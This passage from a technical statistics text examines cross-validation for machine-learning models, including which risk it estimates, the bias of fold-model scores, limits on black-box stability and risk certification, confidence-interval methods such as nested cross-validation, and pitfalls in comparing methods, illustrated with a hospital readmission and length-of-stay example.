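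Lei found a condition under which the choice of centre makes no difference. Let β be the root-mean-square change in the realised risk when a fresh case replaces one training case. If nβ is negligible compared with σ, the same normal approximation, with the same variance, works for both centres. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the standard deviation of the realised risk is at most β√(n/2), which is then negligible compared with σ/√n. For a classifier with an error rate of 20 per cent and 1,000 records, σ is 0.4, so the condition requires that replacing one record typically changes the realised risk by much less than 0.04 percentage points. The condition doesn't remove the bias from training on fewer cases.

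The midpoint predictor violates the condition. If the stays have σ = 1 day and the national figure is one day too high, the three parts are σ₁² = 3, σ₂² = 0.25 and 2ρ = −1, which add up to 2.25. With 100 stays, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.173 around the fold-model risk and 0.150 around the average risk. The covariance is negative because the predictions are too high, so short stays are the hardest to predict but also pull the prediction down towards the true mean. Lei expects a weak positive correlation in most cases, reasoning that a good sample point lowers both the loss and the risk, but shrinkage towards a wrong value is common enough that the sign is not reliable.

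A more general model can show the same ordering. In simulations, Bates and colleagues found that cross-validation estimated both the average risk and the realised risk of the deployed model more closely than it estimated the fold-model risk, even though the most general theorem is centred on the fold-model risk.

### The cost of reusing data

Cross-validation can give a badly wrong estimate even when the average and realised risks are exactly equal. Suppose that patients return at random with probability one half, regardless of their features. The majority rule predicts the more common outcome in its training set for every patient. Either prediction is wrong for half of all future patients, so the realised risk is always 0.5 and equals the average risk.

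Suppose exactly 500 of the 1,000 patients returned. Omitting a patient who returned leaves 499 who did and 500 who didn't, so the rule wrongly predicts that the omitted patient did not return. Omitting a patient who didn't return leads to the opposite prediction, which is also wrong, so the leave-one-out error is 100 per cent.

Exact ties occur in about one sample of 1,000 in forty. In all the other samples of that size, the leave-one-out error equals the training error, which is usually close to 50 per cent. But the rare ties are so misleading that they dominate the mean squared error. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, derived the exact covariance between folds for this rule. With 1,000 cases, their formulas give the following errors:

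| Way of estimating the risk | Root-mean-square error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1,000 fresh validation cases | 1.6 |
| 2-fold cross-validation | 2.0 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 2.2 |
| 10-fold cross-validation | 2.4 |
| 100-fold cross-validation | 3.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 8.1 |

The cross-validation estimate becomes more accurate here as the number of folds falls, and two folds are best. Bounds based on hypothesis stability get worse, however, because each removal takes out more of the sample and is more likely to change the majority. Nachum and colleagues propose the majority rule as a test that any future bound on cross-validation error should pass. Even the training error does as well here as 1,000 fresh cases, since the rule is too simple to overfit much.

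The example extends to any algorithm that picks the classifier with the lowest training error, as long as at least two of its candidates disagree about some patient. If every patient in the population looks like that one and the outcome is a coin toss between the two predictions, the algorithm acts as a majority rule. This gives the lower bound of order √K/n on the worst-case mean squared error, where K is the number of folds. For a fixed K, such as ten, this is still of order 1/n, so the bound grows only by a constant factor. The rate becomes slower only if K grows with the data. On the coin-toss population, even the best K gives a mean squared error 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64, times that of n fresh validation cases.

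Nachum and colleagues (November 2025) show that the error of cross-validation can be larger for other learning rules. For every number of folds K, they construct a rule for which cross-validation has a worst-case mean squared error of at least order K/n. A hold-out estimate from one fold of n/K cases has an error of this order, so averaging over all the folds gains at most a constant factor. They also split the error of cross-validation mainly into the covariance between the scores on different folds and the mean squared difference between R̄_K and R(f̂_n), which they call squared loss stability. The best number of folds depends on which term dominates. Few folds are best for the majority rule, where the covariance dominates, while leave-one-out is best for an algorithm that learns linear functions, where the second term dominates.

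We can learn little about a typical hospital from worst cases over all populations, because its outcomes are not coin tosses. The constructions are more useful for checking theory, and they have already exposed some errors. In 1997 Michael Kearns and Dana Ron stated that leave-one-out can be accurate only if the realised risk is stable. Nachum and colleagues give a counterexample in which removing cases changes the realised risk by 0.25 on average, yet the cross-validation estimate is always exactly right. The original proof failed because positive and negative deviations can cancel. Nachum and colleagues also found a false step in the proof of a 2011 theorem by Satyen Kale and colleagues on cross-validation and mean-square stability. So instability like that of the parity rule is a warning, but it does not prove that cross-validation will fail.

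### Whether data can certify stability

An analyst can prove stability for some algorithms, such as ridge regression and nearest neighbours, from their definitions. For a large neural network or a long pipeline of steps, the analyst can instead run the algorithm on slightly different data sets and see how much the predictions change. In *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, Kim and Barber (2021) asked how much such experiments can establish about stability.

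An algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable at sample size n if removing one training case changes the prediction for a new case by more than ε with probability at most δ. A black-box test may run the algorithm on any data sets, including resampled and simulated ones, but may not inspect its code. The test must be valid without assumptions, meaning it certifies an unstable algorithm as stable with probability at most α, whatever the algorithm and the population.

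The simplest test divides N labelled records into κ = N/n separate data sets. It trains on each with and without one case, compares the predictions for a new patient, and counts the changes larger than ε. Kim and Barber prove that, for continuous data and with enough new patients to test on, no valid black-box test can certify a stable algorithm with probability greater than

α ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ,

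where δ* is the true probability of a large change. In many cases the simple test attains this limit, so cleverer resampling adds nothing.

Let α and δ both be 0.1, and let the algorithm be perfectly stable, so that δ* = 0. If the hospital has 1,000 records and tests for stability when training on all of them, κ is 1 and the limit is α/(1 − δ), or 11 per cent. A test that certified algorithms at random could certify this one 10 per cent of the time. With 10,000 records and the training size still at 1,000, the limit is 29 per cent. The hospital would need 22,000 records to be sure of certifying the algorithm.

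The proof alters the stable algorithm so that it produces a corrupted model whenever one particular value appears in the training data, for example a blood result with a certain string of decimals. It also alters the population so that this value occurs just often enough to make the algorithm unstable. The hospital's records may well not contain the value, and because there are infinitely many possible values, no simulated data set will contain it either. Restricting the algorithm to simple models, even to linear functions or constants, hardly helps, because the algorithm can still use the data to choose among those models in an arbitrary way.

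One could dismiss the result as a product of requiring validity without assumptions, since nobody writes such an algorithm on purpose. When the data can take only finitely many values, as with yes-or-no outcomes and rounded measurements, there are fewer possible special values to check. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that computing time then becomes a limit, and that exhaustive search is essentially the only valid test left. In the same example, a test limited to ten full-size training runs cannot exceed 29 per cent power, however much data there is. If the number of possible feature values is also far larger than the total number of training cases used in those runs, a shortage of data imposes its own limit, although records without outcomes now count towards the supply.

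An analyst can also make an algorithm more stable instead of testing it, for example by bagging, which averages models trained on many random resamples. This changes the predictor that the hospital deploys, and Luo and Barber note that such methods can waste some of the data's information when each model trains on only a subsample.

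## Confidence intervals and the quantity they cover

A cross-validation score often comes with a margin of error. Suppose the hospital's ten-fold estimate is an error rate of 20 per cent on 1,000 records. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the 1,000 held-out losses by √1,000, which gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and a 90 per cent interval of 20 ± 2.1 points. Write e_i for the loss on record i when its fold is held out, and ē for the average of these losses. The interval is

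ē ± z · SE, with SE² = Σ(e_i − ē)² / (n(n − 1)),

where z is 1.645 for 90 per cent. Bates and colleagues call it the naive interval. It is often too narrow, and the formula does not reveal which risk the interval is meant to contain.

### Correlated losses

The formula would be right if the losses were independent, but every record also helps to train the models that score other records. Three numbers describe the resulting dependence: the variance a₁ of a single loss, the covariance a₂ of two losses in the same fold, and the covariance a₃ of two losses in different folds. Each record shares its fold with n/K − 1 others and has n − n/K records outside it, so

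Var(ē) = (1/n) [a₁ + (n/K − 1)a₂ + (n − n/K)a₃].

The naive interval assumes that a₂ and a₃ are zero, but a₂ is the variance of a fold model's realised risk. One model scores all the records in a fold. With its training data fixed, the losses on those records are independent, and their common mean is the model's realised risk. The losses are correlated only because that risk depends on the training data.

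The covariance a₃ has two sources. With ten folds and 1,000 records, any two fold models share 800 of their 900 training records, so their risks tend to rise and fall together. Each of the two records also helps train the model that scores the other. This second effect can be negative, as it is for the predictor that averages the hospital's own mean stay with a national figure that is too high. For that predictor, the naive interval is wider than it needs to be for the average risk.

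The covariances are more often positive. For leave-one-out on ten Gaussian stays with variance 1, each fold has one record, so a₂ drops out of the formula. The correlation between any two losses is only 0.012, but each loss is correlated with nine others. The true variance of the estimate is 0.274, while the naive formula gives 0.244 on average.

The understatement can be much worse. In one example, Bates and colleagues fitted a sparse logistic regression, which uses a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, to 90 cases with 1,000 features. The best possible classifier had an error rate of 20 per cent. Intervals that should have missed the realised risk in 10 per cent of runs missed it in 31 per cent.

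The underestimated variance explains almost all of this failure. The naive variance estimate was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor of √2.65, or about 1.6. An interval meant to extend 1.645 standard errors each way therefore extended only 1.01, and a normal variable falls outside that range 31 per cent of the time. With 90 cases, an average correlation of 0.018 between losses is enough to produce an error of this size in the variance estimate.

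The problem also occurs in ordinary least squares. With 20 features, the naive interval had poor coverage until the sample reached about 400 cases. Changing the number of folds made little difference. When the number of features grew in proportion to the number of cases, more data did not fix the poor coverage. Even after Bates and colleagues used the known truth to remove the intervals' bias, the intervals still missed too often on both sides.

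### Why one run is not enough

In 2004 Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no estimate computed from a single run of cross-validation is unbiased for Var(ē) under every distribution. Estimating a₁, a₂ and a₃ from the losses of one run and putting them into the formula therefore can't give such an estimate.

We can't estimate the variance of the average loss, ē, without bias because the mean loss, μ, is unknown. The average squared loss has expectation a₁ + μ². The average product of two losses has expectation a₂ + μ² within a fold and a₃ + μ² across folds. Combining these averages with the weights in the variance formula, 1/n, (n/K − 1)/n and (n − n/K)/n, gives ē². Because the weights add up to 1, its expectation is Var(ē) + μ². The run provides no separate unbiased estimate of μ² to subtract.

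The theorem rules out an estimate that is unbiased for all distributions, but it allows procedures that train more models and estimates that are approximately right for stable algorithms.

### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues take the second route. Set some records aside and let C be a cross-validation estimate computed from the rest. Let R be the realised risk of the model trained on all of the rest, and H its average loss on the records set aside. Then

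E[(C − R)²] = E[(C − H)²] − E[(H − R)²].

The difference between the cross-validation estimate C and the hold-out estimate H is C − H = (C − R) + (R − H), where R is the realised risk. With the training records fixed, C and R are fixed and H has mean R, so the cross term in the square of this sum averages zero. The mean of (C − R)², which is the error we want to know, therefore equals the mean of (C − H)² minus the mean of (H − R)². We can estimate both of these means without knowing R, because we can compute C − H directly and the mean of (H − R)² is the ordinary sampling variance of a hold-out estimate.

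With 1,000 records and ten folds, the procedure is:

1. Set aside one fold of 100 records and run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 900 to get C.
2. Train a model on all 900 and score it on the 100 to get H.
3. Record (C − H)², and the variance of the 100 losses divided by 100.
4. Repeat for every fold, and then for many random partitions. Bates and colleagues used 200.
5. Subtract the average of the variances from the average of the squared differences.
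6. Multiply the result by 0.9, or (K − 1)/K in general.

Step 5 gives an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of nine-fold cross-validation on 900 records. Step 6 adjusts this estimate to 1,000 records by assuming that the error shrinks as 1/n, which may introduce bias.

The subtraction gives a noisy estimate, which can even be negative, because the result is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the classifier's error rate is 20 per cent, for example, the variance of H is 0.0016, while the mean squared error of C is only about 0.0002. Bates and colleagues therefore restrict the standard error to lie between the naive one and √K times the naive one. The lower limit keeps the interval at least as wide as one built from the naive standard error, even when the covariances are negative.

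They centre the interval on the average of the C's, corrected for sample size. The models used to compute C are trained on 800 records, while those in ordinary ten-fold cross-validation are trained on 900. The difference between the average of the C's and the ordinary cross-validation score shows how much the extra 100 records helped. If average risk has the form α + β/n, multiplying this difference by 1 + (K − 2)/K, which is 1.8 for K = 10, gives the correction for training on all 1,000 records.

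This procedure requires about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. A model trained without folds 3 and 7 can be used when either fold is set aside, so each partition needs 45 models, one for each pair of folds, plus ten more for step 2. Two hundred partitions therefore require 11,000 fits instead of ten. This took about ten seconds on a personal computer for the sparse logistic regression, but it would take more than a year for a model that takes an hour to train.

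The name "nested cross-validation" can mislead, because in applied work it usually means tuning a model inside each training part. *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance* (Kucukakcali, Akbulut and Sarici, 2026) uses it in that sense to predict one-year mortality in 165 patients with liver cancer. Inner folds are used to set the tuning parameters and outer folds to score the result. The paper computes its intervals by resampling the pooled predictions 2,000 times. This treats the fitted models as given, so, like the naive interval, it omits variation from retraining.

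### Coverage in simulations and on real data

The table shows how often nominal 90 per cent intervals missed the realised risk in experiments by Bates and colleagues, where the target miss rate is 10 per cent. The last column gives the width of the nested interval relative to the naive one.

| Setting | Cases | Features | Naive interval missed | Nested interval missed | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
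| Logistic regression (best error rate 33%) | 100 | 20 | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 90 | 1,000 | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Same, correlated features | 90 | 1,000 | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
| Same, independent features | 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Sparse linear regression | 50 | 500 | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Sparse linear regression | 100 | 500 | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |
| Crime rates in US communities | 50 | 99 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
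| Crime rates in US communities | 100 | 99 | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |
| Corn or oats, from radar images | 50 | 174 | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |

Nested cross-validation did better in every row, but its miss rate was sometimes still too high. Its worst result was for crime rates with 50 communities, where it missed 14 per cent of the time even though its intervals were nearly three times as wide as the naive ones. In almost all of those misses (13 of the 14 percentage points), the model's error was above the interval, which is the more dangerous direction for someone about to use the model. An 80/20 split of the same data missed 34 per cent of the time, and its interval was based on only ten test communities.

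Efron's .632 bootstrap, an older method, was competitive in some of these experiments. Its standard error is based on how much each case influences the estimate. For crime rates with 50 communities, its intervals missed 9 per cent of the time and were slightly wider than the nested ones. For sparse logistic regression with 90 cases, they missed 7 per cent of the time and were narrower. But the .632 estimate can be badly biased. For the 50 communities, it averaged 0.047, while the true error was 0.029.

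### Covering a risk that the estimate does not follow

Nested intervals are designed to cover the realised risk, even though cross-validation was found to estimate the average risk better. Bates and colleagues chose this target for a practical reason. The identity works because a held-out fold gives an unbiased estimate of one model's realised risk, and they know of no comparable way to estimate the error relative to the average risk.

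Coverage is a property of the procedure over repeated draws of the training data, so an interval can cover the realised risk in 90 per cent of draws without containing any information about a particular model. For example, in least squares with 100 cases, 20 features and a known noise variance of 1, the realised risk has mean 1.253 and standard deviation 0.09. The fixed interval 1.253 ± 0.15 therefore covers it in about 90 per cent of samples, but every hospital fitting such a model would report this same interval without using its outcome data.

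If the noise variance is unknown, the hospital has to estimate the risk from its residuals. The estimate RC_p is independent of the realised risk and typically differs from it by 0.22, and from the average risk by 0.20. The interval RC_p ± 0.36 therefore covers the realised risk in about 90 per cent of samples. An interval designed only for the average risk, RC_p ± 0.32, would cover the realised risk in about 87 per cent of samples.

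The extra width allows for variation among models, but it is the same for good and bad models. The wider interval covers the risk of the hospital's model with probability 93 per cent if that risk equals the average, but only 81 per cent if it is two standard deviations above average. The hospital cannot tell which case applies to its model.

An interval of this kind has a marginal guarantee, meaning that its coverage holds on average over the data sets the hospital might have received. For a nested cross-validation interval, even that guarantee is only approximate, because Bates and colleagues prove that the error estimate is unbiased for a slightly smaller sample but don't prove that the interval has the right coverage.

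### Intervals for other targets

Bayle and colleagues' interval is almost identical to the naive one. One of their two variance estimates divides by n instead of n − 1, so with 1,000 records the standard errors differ by 0.05 per cent. Yet they prove that for stable algorithms the interval has exactly the right coverage in the limit, although the risk it covers is the fold-model risk.

The change of target does not fully explain the naive interval's failures, because in least squares with 100 cases the estimate was even further from the fold-model risk than from the realised risk. The limit theorem evidently does not give a good approximation at that sample size.

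Austern and Zhou estimate the average risk for training sets of size n(K − 1)/K, so their standard error has to include variation from training. They split the data in half, cross-validate one half, and replace its records one at a time with records from the other half. After each replacement, they repeat the cross-validation and measure how much the estimate changes. The sum of the squared changes, suitably scaled, estimates the variance.

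Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) show in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* that the original scaling of these intervals made the standard error too large by a factor of √2. Replacing one record with an independent one produces a difference with twice the variance that a single record contributes, and the formula did not halve it. Bates and colleagues had earlier found these intervals about twice as wide as those from nested cross-validation, with 200 cases and 20 features. The scaling error explains part of that excess, and much of the rest probably comes from running cross-validation on only half the data.

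O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate each record's effect on the estimate as a test case from its effect as a training case, and derive an exact formula for the variance. To leading order, the variance of K-fold cross-validation around the average risk does not depend on K, which fits the finding that changing the number of folds hardly helps the naive interval. The terms for training effects vanish to leading order when logistic regression is scored by log loss, the loss it minimises, so the naive standard error is correct in large samples. It can be wrong when the analyst scores the same model by a different loss, such as the squared error of its predicted probabilities.

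Cai and colleagues also target the average risk at a chosen training size. They resample the records and repeat the whole cross-validation, which avoids deriving a variance formula for complicated methods such as random forests.

In 2003 Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed two intervals based on repeated random splits. Their corrected resampled-t interval starts from the variance S² of the scores across K splits, each with n₁ training and n₂ test cases. If the splits were independent, the squared standard error would be S²/K. Nadeau and Bengio use instead

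SE² = (1/K + n₂/n₁) S².

The extra term comes from assuming that two scores have a correlation of n₂/n. That value would be exact if the scores depended only on which cases were tested, not on which cases were used to train the model. With 25 splits of 90 to 10, the correction nearly doubles the standard error. It also stops the interval from shrinking towards zero width as the analyst adds more splits of the same data.

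Their conservative-Z interval avoids that assumption. It divides the data into two halves, runs the repeated splits separately in each, and squares the difference between the two results. Because the halves share no records, half of this square is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a sample of size n/2. The interval is called conservative because the variance at the full size is usually smaller. Averaging over several random divisions makes the estimate steadier.

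The table compares the methods for 1,000 records, with ten folds for the cross-validation methods. The two intervals by Nadeau and Bengio have no formally proved target, so for them the table gives the expected value of the estimate at their centre.

| Interval | Target | Proof of coverage in large samples | Model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, or Bayle and colleagues | Fold-model risk | Yes, for stable algorithms | 10 |
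| Austern and Zhou, corrected | Average risk at 900 cases | Yes, under stricter conditions | About 5,000 |
| Corrected resampled-t, 25 splits | Average risk at 900 cases | No | 25 |
| Conservative-Z, 10 divisions and 5 splits | Average risk at the training size of the splits | No | 105 |
| Nested, 200 partitions | Realised risk of the deployed model | No | 11,000 |

Some intervals based on concentration inequalities are valid at every sample size, but they tend to be too wide to use. Bayle and colleagues tried one for ridge regression, and with standardised features it was at least 91 times as wide as the widest of their own intervals.

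### Benchmark results

In the largest comparison so far, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested 13 confidence interval methods on 19 regression and classification problems with 100 to 10,000 cases. They drew 500 training sets for most combinations of problem, algorithm and sample size, and measured each model's risk on 100,000 further cases. This let them check coverage of the realised risk and the average risk separately.

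The three methods that did best were nested cross-validation and the two by Nadeau and Bengio, none of which has a proof of coverage. For samples of about 100, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation with at least 25 random partitions into five folds, or conservative-Z. For larger samples, they recommend the corrected resampled-t interval with at least 25 splits into 90% training and 10% test data, or conservative-Z, which has slightly better coverage but slightly wider intervals. So 25 model fits would be a reasonable start for the hospital's 1,000 records.

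The interval of Bayle and colleagues was narrow but covered the realised and average risks too rarely. For algorithms that kept improving with more data, its coverage of those risks fell as the sample grew, while its coverage of the fold-model risk stayed stable. Sample-size bias causes this fall, because the interval narrows around the fold-model risk and so excludes the realised and average risks more often. For decision trees, coverage also got worse as the number of folds increased.

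Nested cross-validation did noticeably worse with tuned models, especially a neural network. To save computation, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues used only three partitions for these models, and almost every standard error for the network was set by the method's built-in limits instead of the estimate itself. None of the 13 methods explicitly models the randomness of the training algorithm, such as random starting weights or a random search for tuning parameters.

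Whether a point estimate came closer to the realised or the average risk depended more on the algorithm and the data than on the method. Every method covered the two risks about equally often. This agrees with the experiments by Bates and colleagues, where switching from one risk to the other usually changed the miss rate by only a few percentage points. At least in these experiments, mistakes about the variance of the estimate affect coverage more than the choice between realised and average risk does. But these coverage rates are calculated over many training sets, so they do not show how well an interval works for an unusually bad model.

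The main averages also exclude three regression problems, on which all the methods did very badly under squared error. Their data had extreme outliers, heavy tails or strongly correlated features, and a few huge losses can make any estimate of the variance unreliable. Coverage improved considerably when Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues used a loss that limits the effect of extreme errors.

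## Evaluating and comparing training algorithms with limited data

A hospital that recommends its method to other hospitals needs to know the average risk μ_n. Cross-validation estimates are centred close to μ_n, but this alone does not show that μ_n is below a given limit. Without assumptions about the algorithm, showing that requires many times more data than a single training set.

### Certifying a low average risk

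Suppose the hospital wants to certify that its algorithm, trained on n = 1,000 records, has an average error rate below τ = 30 per cent. It has N labelled records in all. Luo and Barber treat this as a test of

H₀: μ_n ≥ τ against H₁: μ_n < τ.

In a black-box test, in much the same sense as Kim and Barber used for stability, the analyst may run the algorithm and examine the fitted models but not read the code. Comparing a cross-validation score with τ is one such test. A valid test has probability at most α of certifying that the average risk is below τ when it is actually τ or more, whatever the algorithm and the population. Its power is the probability that it certifies an algorithm whose average risk is below τ.

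If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error, the power of a valid test never exceeds α. A hospital predicting length of stay would do just as well to ignore its data and certify at random 5 per cent of the time. For a bounded loss the limit is

power ≤ α (1 + (τ̃ − μ_n)/(R_max − τ̃))^(N/n).

Here R_max is the largest risk any predictor could have on this population, and τ̃ = τ(1 + (1/α − 1)/N) is slightly larger than τ. Both theorems assume that the features or outcomes can take infinitely many values.

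The limit depends mainly on the exponent N/n. In the table, α is 5 per cent, the algorithm's true average error rate is 20 per cent, and the best possible classifier has an error rate of 15 per cent. Reversing all of that classifier's predictions gives the worst possible classifier, so R_max is 85 per cent. The table compares the limit with the power of a simple test. For this test, the analyst splits the data into batches of n + 1 records and, in each batch, trains a model on n records and scores it on the remaining one. The losses are independent, and each equals 1 with probability μ_n, so the analyst can compare the number of errors with a binomial distribution.

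| Records N | Batches of 1,001 | Limit for any valid test | Power of the simple test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 5,005 | 5 | 12% | 10% |
| 10,010 | 10 | 27% | 16% |
| 20,020 | 20 | 100% | 25% |
| 100,100 | 100 | 100% | 74% |

With only a few batches, no amount of resampling or cross-validation can do much better than the simple test, even though that test scores only one patient for every thousand it trains on. Luo and Barber prove this only for R_max close to 1 and for so few batches that even an error-free run would be weak evidence, which here means at most eight. Beyond eight batches, the values in the two columns diverge, and the theorem leaves open whether a better test could certify the algorithm with 20,000 records.

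### An algorithm that rarely fails

The limit comes from a construction like Kim and Barber's. The altered algorithm returns the worst possible classifier whenever its training data contain a specific "poison" record, which is very unlikely to turn up anywhere in the test. In the altered population, a share c of patients have this record.

A training set of n cases avoids the poison with probability (1 − c)^n, so the altered algorithm has an average risk of about

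(1 − c)^n μ_n + (1 − (1 − c)^n) R_max.

In the example, a poison share of one patient in 6,000 raises the average risk from 20 to 30 per cent, because about 15 per cent of training sets then contain the poison. A valid test can certify the altered algorithm with probability at most α. But with probability (1 − c)^N, none of the hospital's N records contains the poison, and the test then almost always runs exactly as it would with the original algorithm. So (1 − c)^N times the power on the original algorithm is at most α. Choosing c to make the altered risk equal to τ gives the limit above, apart from the small correction in τ̃. If the loss is unbounded, the poison can be arbitrarily rare and the corrupted model arbitrarily bad, so the N records are useless for certifying the algorithm.

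A researcher can raise N/n by lowering n. With N = 1,000 records and a training size of n = 50, N/n is 20. But most algorithms predict worse when trained on 50 records than on all 1,000, and a certificate for an algorithm trained on 50 records does not apply to the same algorithm trained on 1,000.

### Why stability seldom helps

By the usual measures, the corruption makes the algorithm only slightly less stable, so the altered algorithm can't be dismissed as unreasonably unstable. Removing a given patient switches it between its good and bad behaviour only if that patient has the poison record, which happens at most once in 6,000 times. Luo and Barber prove that the limit on power stays the same even if the test only has to be valid for algorithms whose loss on a new case changes by at most 2B/n on average when one training case is removed, where B is the upper limit of the loss. With 1,000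 records and zero–one loss, this means that the same limit would apply even if the analyst knew that removing a patient changes the verdict on a new patient at most once in 500 times on average.

Stability helps only when it is stronger still. If β is the average change in the loss, then for an algorithm without a random seed

E|R(f̂_n) − μ_n| ≤ 2nβ.

When β is much smaller than 1/n, almost every training set gives a model with nearly the same risk, so the hospital can estimate μ_n by testing a single model. Luo and Barber describe the fitted models in this regime as essentially nonrandom. They find no intermediate regime in which moderate stability makes the problem moderately easier. This is consistent with the central limit theorems for cross-validation. Austern and Zhou's theorem for the average risk assumes stability of roughly this strength, while the 2020 theorem of Bayle and colleagues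 assumes a weaker condition and applies to the fold-model risk instead.

Certifying one fitted model is far easier than certifying the algorithm that produced it. Suppose the hospital trains on 1,000 records, and the resulting classifier has a realised risk of 20 per cent. By counting errors on 200 fresh patients, the hospital can show at the 5 per cent level that this risk is below 30 per cent, with a power above 90 per cent whatever the algorithm. If it uses the same 1,200 records to certify the algorithm, no valid black-box test has a power above about 6 per cent. The algorithm's average risk, which cross-validation targets, is therefore much harder to certify. A rare poison record does not undermine the hold-out test, because the fitted model is already either corrupted or not, and the test measures that model's errors directly.

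Requiring validity for every possible algorithm is very strict, and someone who recommends logistic regression knows a good deal about how it behaves. Luo and Barber note that the average risk of nearest neighbours is fairly easy to estimate even when the population is unknown. Their result matters most for complicated pipelines that nobody can analyse, and they leave open which mild assumptions would be enough for those.

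### Ranking two methods

The hospital may only want to know which of two methods is better. Again, the question can be about the two fitted models or about the two algorithms. Luo and Barber extend their limit to comparing algorithms by treating the pair as one algorithm that outputs two predictions, with a loss that depends on the difference between the two predictions' losses. If the average error rates are 20 and 25 per cent at n = 1,000, a valid black-box test with 10,000 records has a power of at most about 10 per cent.

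Against this stands Wager's finding that subtracting one method's cross-validation score from another's reveals the better method. The argument was already implicit in a proof by Yang (2007), in *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures*. Under squared error, let ε_i be the noise in outcome i, meaning its distance from the best possible prediction, and let d_i be the distance from the fold model's prediction to the best possible one. Expanding the square splits the cross-validation estimate into three averages:

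(1/n) Σ ε_i² + (2/n) Σ ε_i d_i + (1/n) Σ d_i².

The average of ε_i² is the same for every method scored on the same data, but it varies from sample to sample by order n^(−1/2). If the typical size of d_i is n^(−γ), with γ between 1/4 and 1/2, the average of d_i² is of order n^(−2γ) and the cross term is of order n^(−1/2−γ). With γ = 1/3 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the noise is 0.01, the excess error is 0.002 and the cross term is 0.0005. The noise cancels in the difference between two scores, and the excess errors dominate the remaining terms. Cross-validation therefore picks the better method with probability tending to 1 if it is better by at least a constant factor.

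The two results rest on different assumptions. Wager assumes that the excess error of almost every fitted model shrinks at a known kind of rate, which rules out an algorithm that produces a terrible model from 15 per cent of its training sets. The conclusion also concerns a fixed pair of methods as n grows, so it does not give an error rate for a hospital with 1,000 records. The assumption is reasonable for smoothing methods with known convergence rates, but for a new pipeline it may be what the researcher needs to establish.

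Cancellation also fails when both methods are too accurate for the size of the test set. For a split into n₁ training and n₂ test cases, Yang requires that √n₂ times the worse method's typical unsquared excess error grow without limit. When that error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, as it does for most flexible methods, an even split is enough under mild conditions. When both methods converge at the rate 1/√n, the ratio of test cases to training cases must grow without limit, whereas ordinary cross-validation uses most of the cases for training.

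The length-of-stay predictor shows the problem. Suppose the hospital can either quote a published national figure or quote its own average, and that the national figure happens to be exactly right. Quoting the national figure is then better in every sample. Yang analysed this pair of rules for Gaussian data, averaging the scores over all splits of a given size. In large samples, the chance of choosing the hospital's own average is the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 1 + n/n₁:

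| Share of stays used for training | Chance of choosing the worse rule |
|---|---|
| All but one | 16% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

Collecting more stays does not reduce these chances. The mistake has little effect on prediction, since the hospital's own average is off by only about σ/√n, but it matters to a researcher who wants to report which rule is right. Yang found the same pattern in simulations comparing a straight line, a quadratic and a smoothing spline. When the true relationship was a straight line, larger samples did not help at a fixed split. When it had a dip that only the spline could fit, repeated splits with 90 per cent of the data for training worked well. Lei describes another remedy, which uses differences between scores to build a confidence set of methods that are statistically indistinguishable from the best, then chooses the simplest method in the set.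 This can find the right set of features in linear regression problems where ordinary K-fold cross-validation fails.

### Intervals for a difference

In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) show that a confidence interval for a difference in risk can be narrow but wrong, even though shared noise cancels in the difference. They estimate the difference between the fold-model risks of two methods, which is an easier target than Luo and Barber's difference in average risk.

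As for a single method, the usual interval is valid if n times the mean-square loss stability is negligible relative to the variance of the loss among patients. A single Lasso regression, which uses a penalty to set some coefficients to zero, meets this condition because its loss stability shrinks faster than 1/n while the variance does not shrink. When two Lasso fits with penalties of √n and √n + 1 are compared, the variance of the difference falls as fast as 1/n², but its loss stability may fall only as n^(−5/2), so the ratio of n times the stability to the variance grows at least as fast as √n instead of shrinking to zero. Taking the difference cancels so much of the variation among patients that the variation from training is no longer negligible.

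This happens whenever at least one feature has a true coefficient of zero, even with Gaussian data and a correct linear model. In simulations with ten features, six of them useless, and between 100 and 100,000 cases, the usual formula underestimated the variance of the difference. Ridge regression did not have this problem. So even if two methods are stable, a hospital cannot assume that an interval for their difference is sound, especially when the methods differ only in a tuning parameter.

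Bayle and colleagues offer a safe alternative, which builds a 95 per cent interval for the difference between two methods from a 97.5 per cent interval for each. Its lower end is the first method's lower end minus the second's upper end, and its upper end is the first method's upper end minus the second's lower end. This interval is valid whenever the separate intervals are, but it can be much wider because it doesn't take advantage of the noise the two methods share.

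### The score of the winner

Even when cross-validation picks a good method, the winning score is too optimistic as an estimate of that method's risk. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this on simulated data. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 20 cases in each of two classes and 6,000 features that had the same distribution in both, so any classifier would be wrong half the time. For each data set they tried many values of the tuning parameters, kept the values with the lowest cross-validated error, and tested the resulting classifier on 20,000 new cases.

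| | Shrunken centroids | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error on new cases | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Mean of the lowest cross-validated error | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Data sets where that error was below 30% | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Data sets where it was too low by over 20 points | 22.2% | 25.3% |

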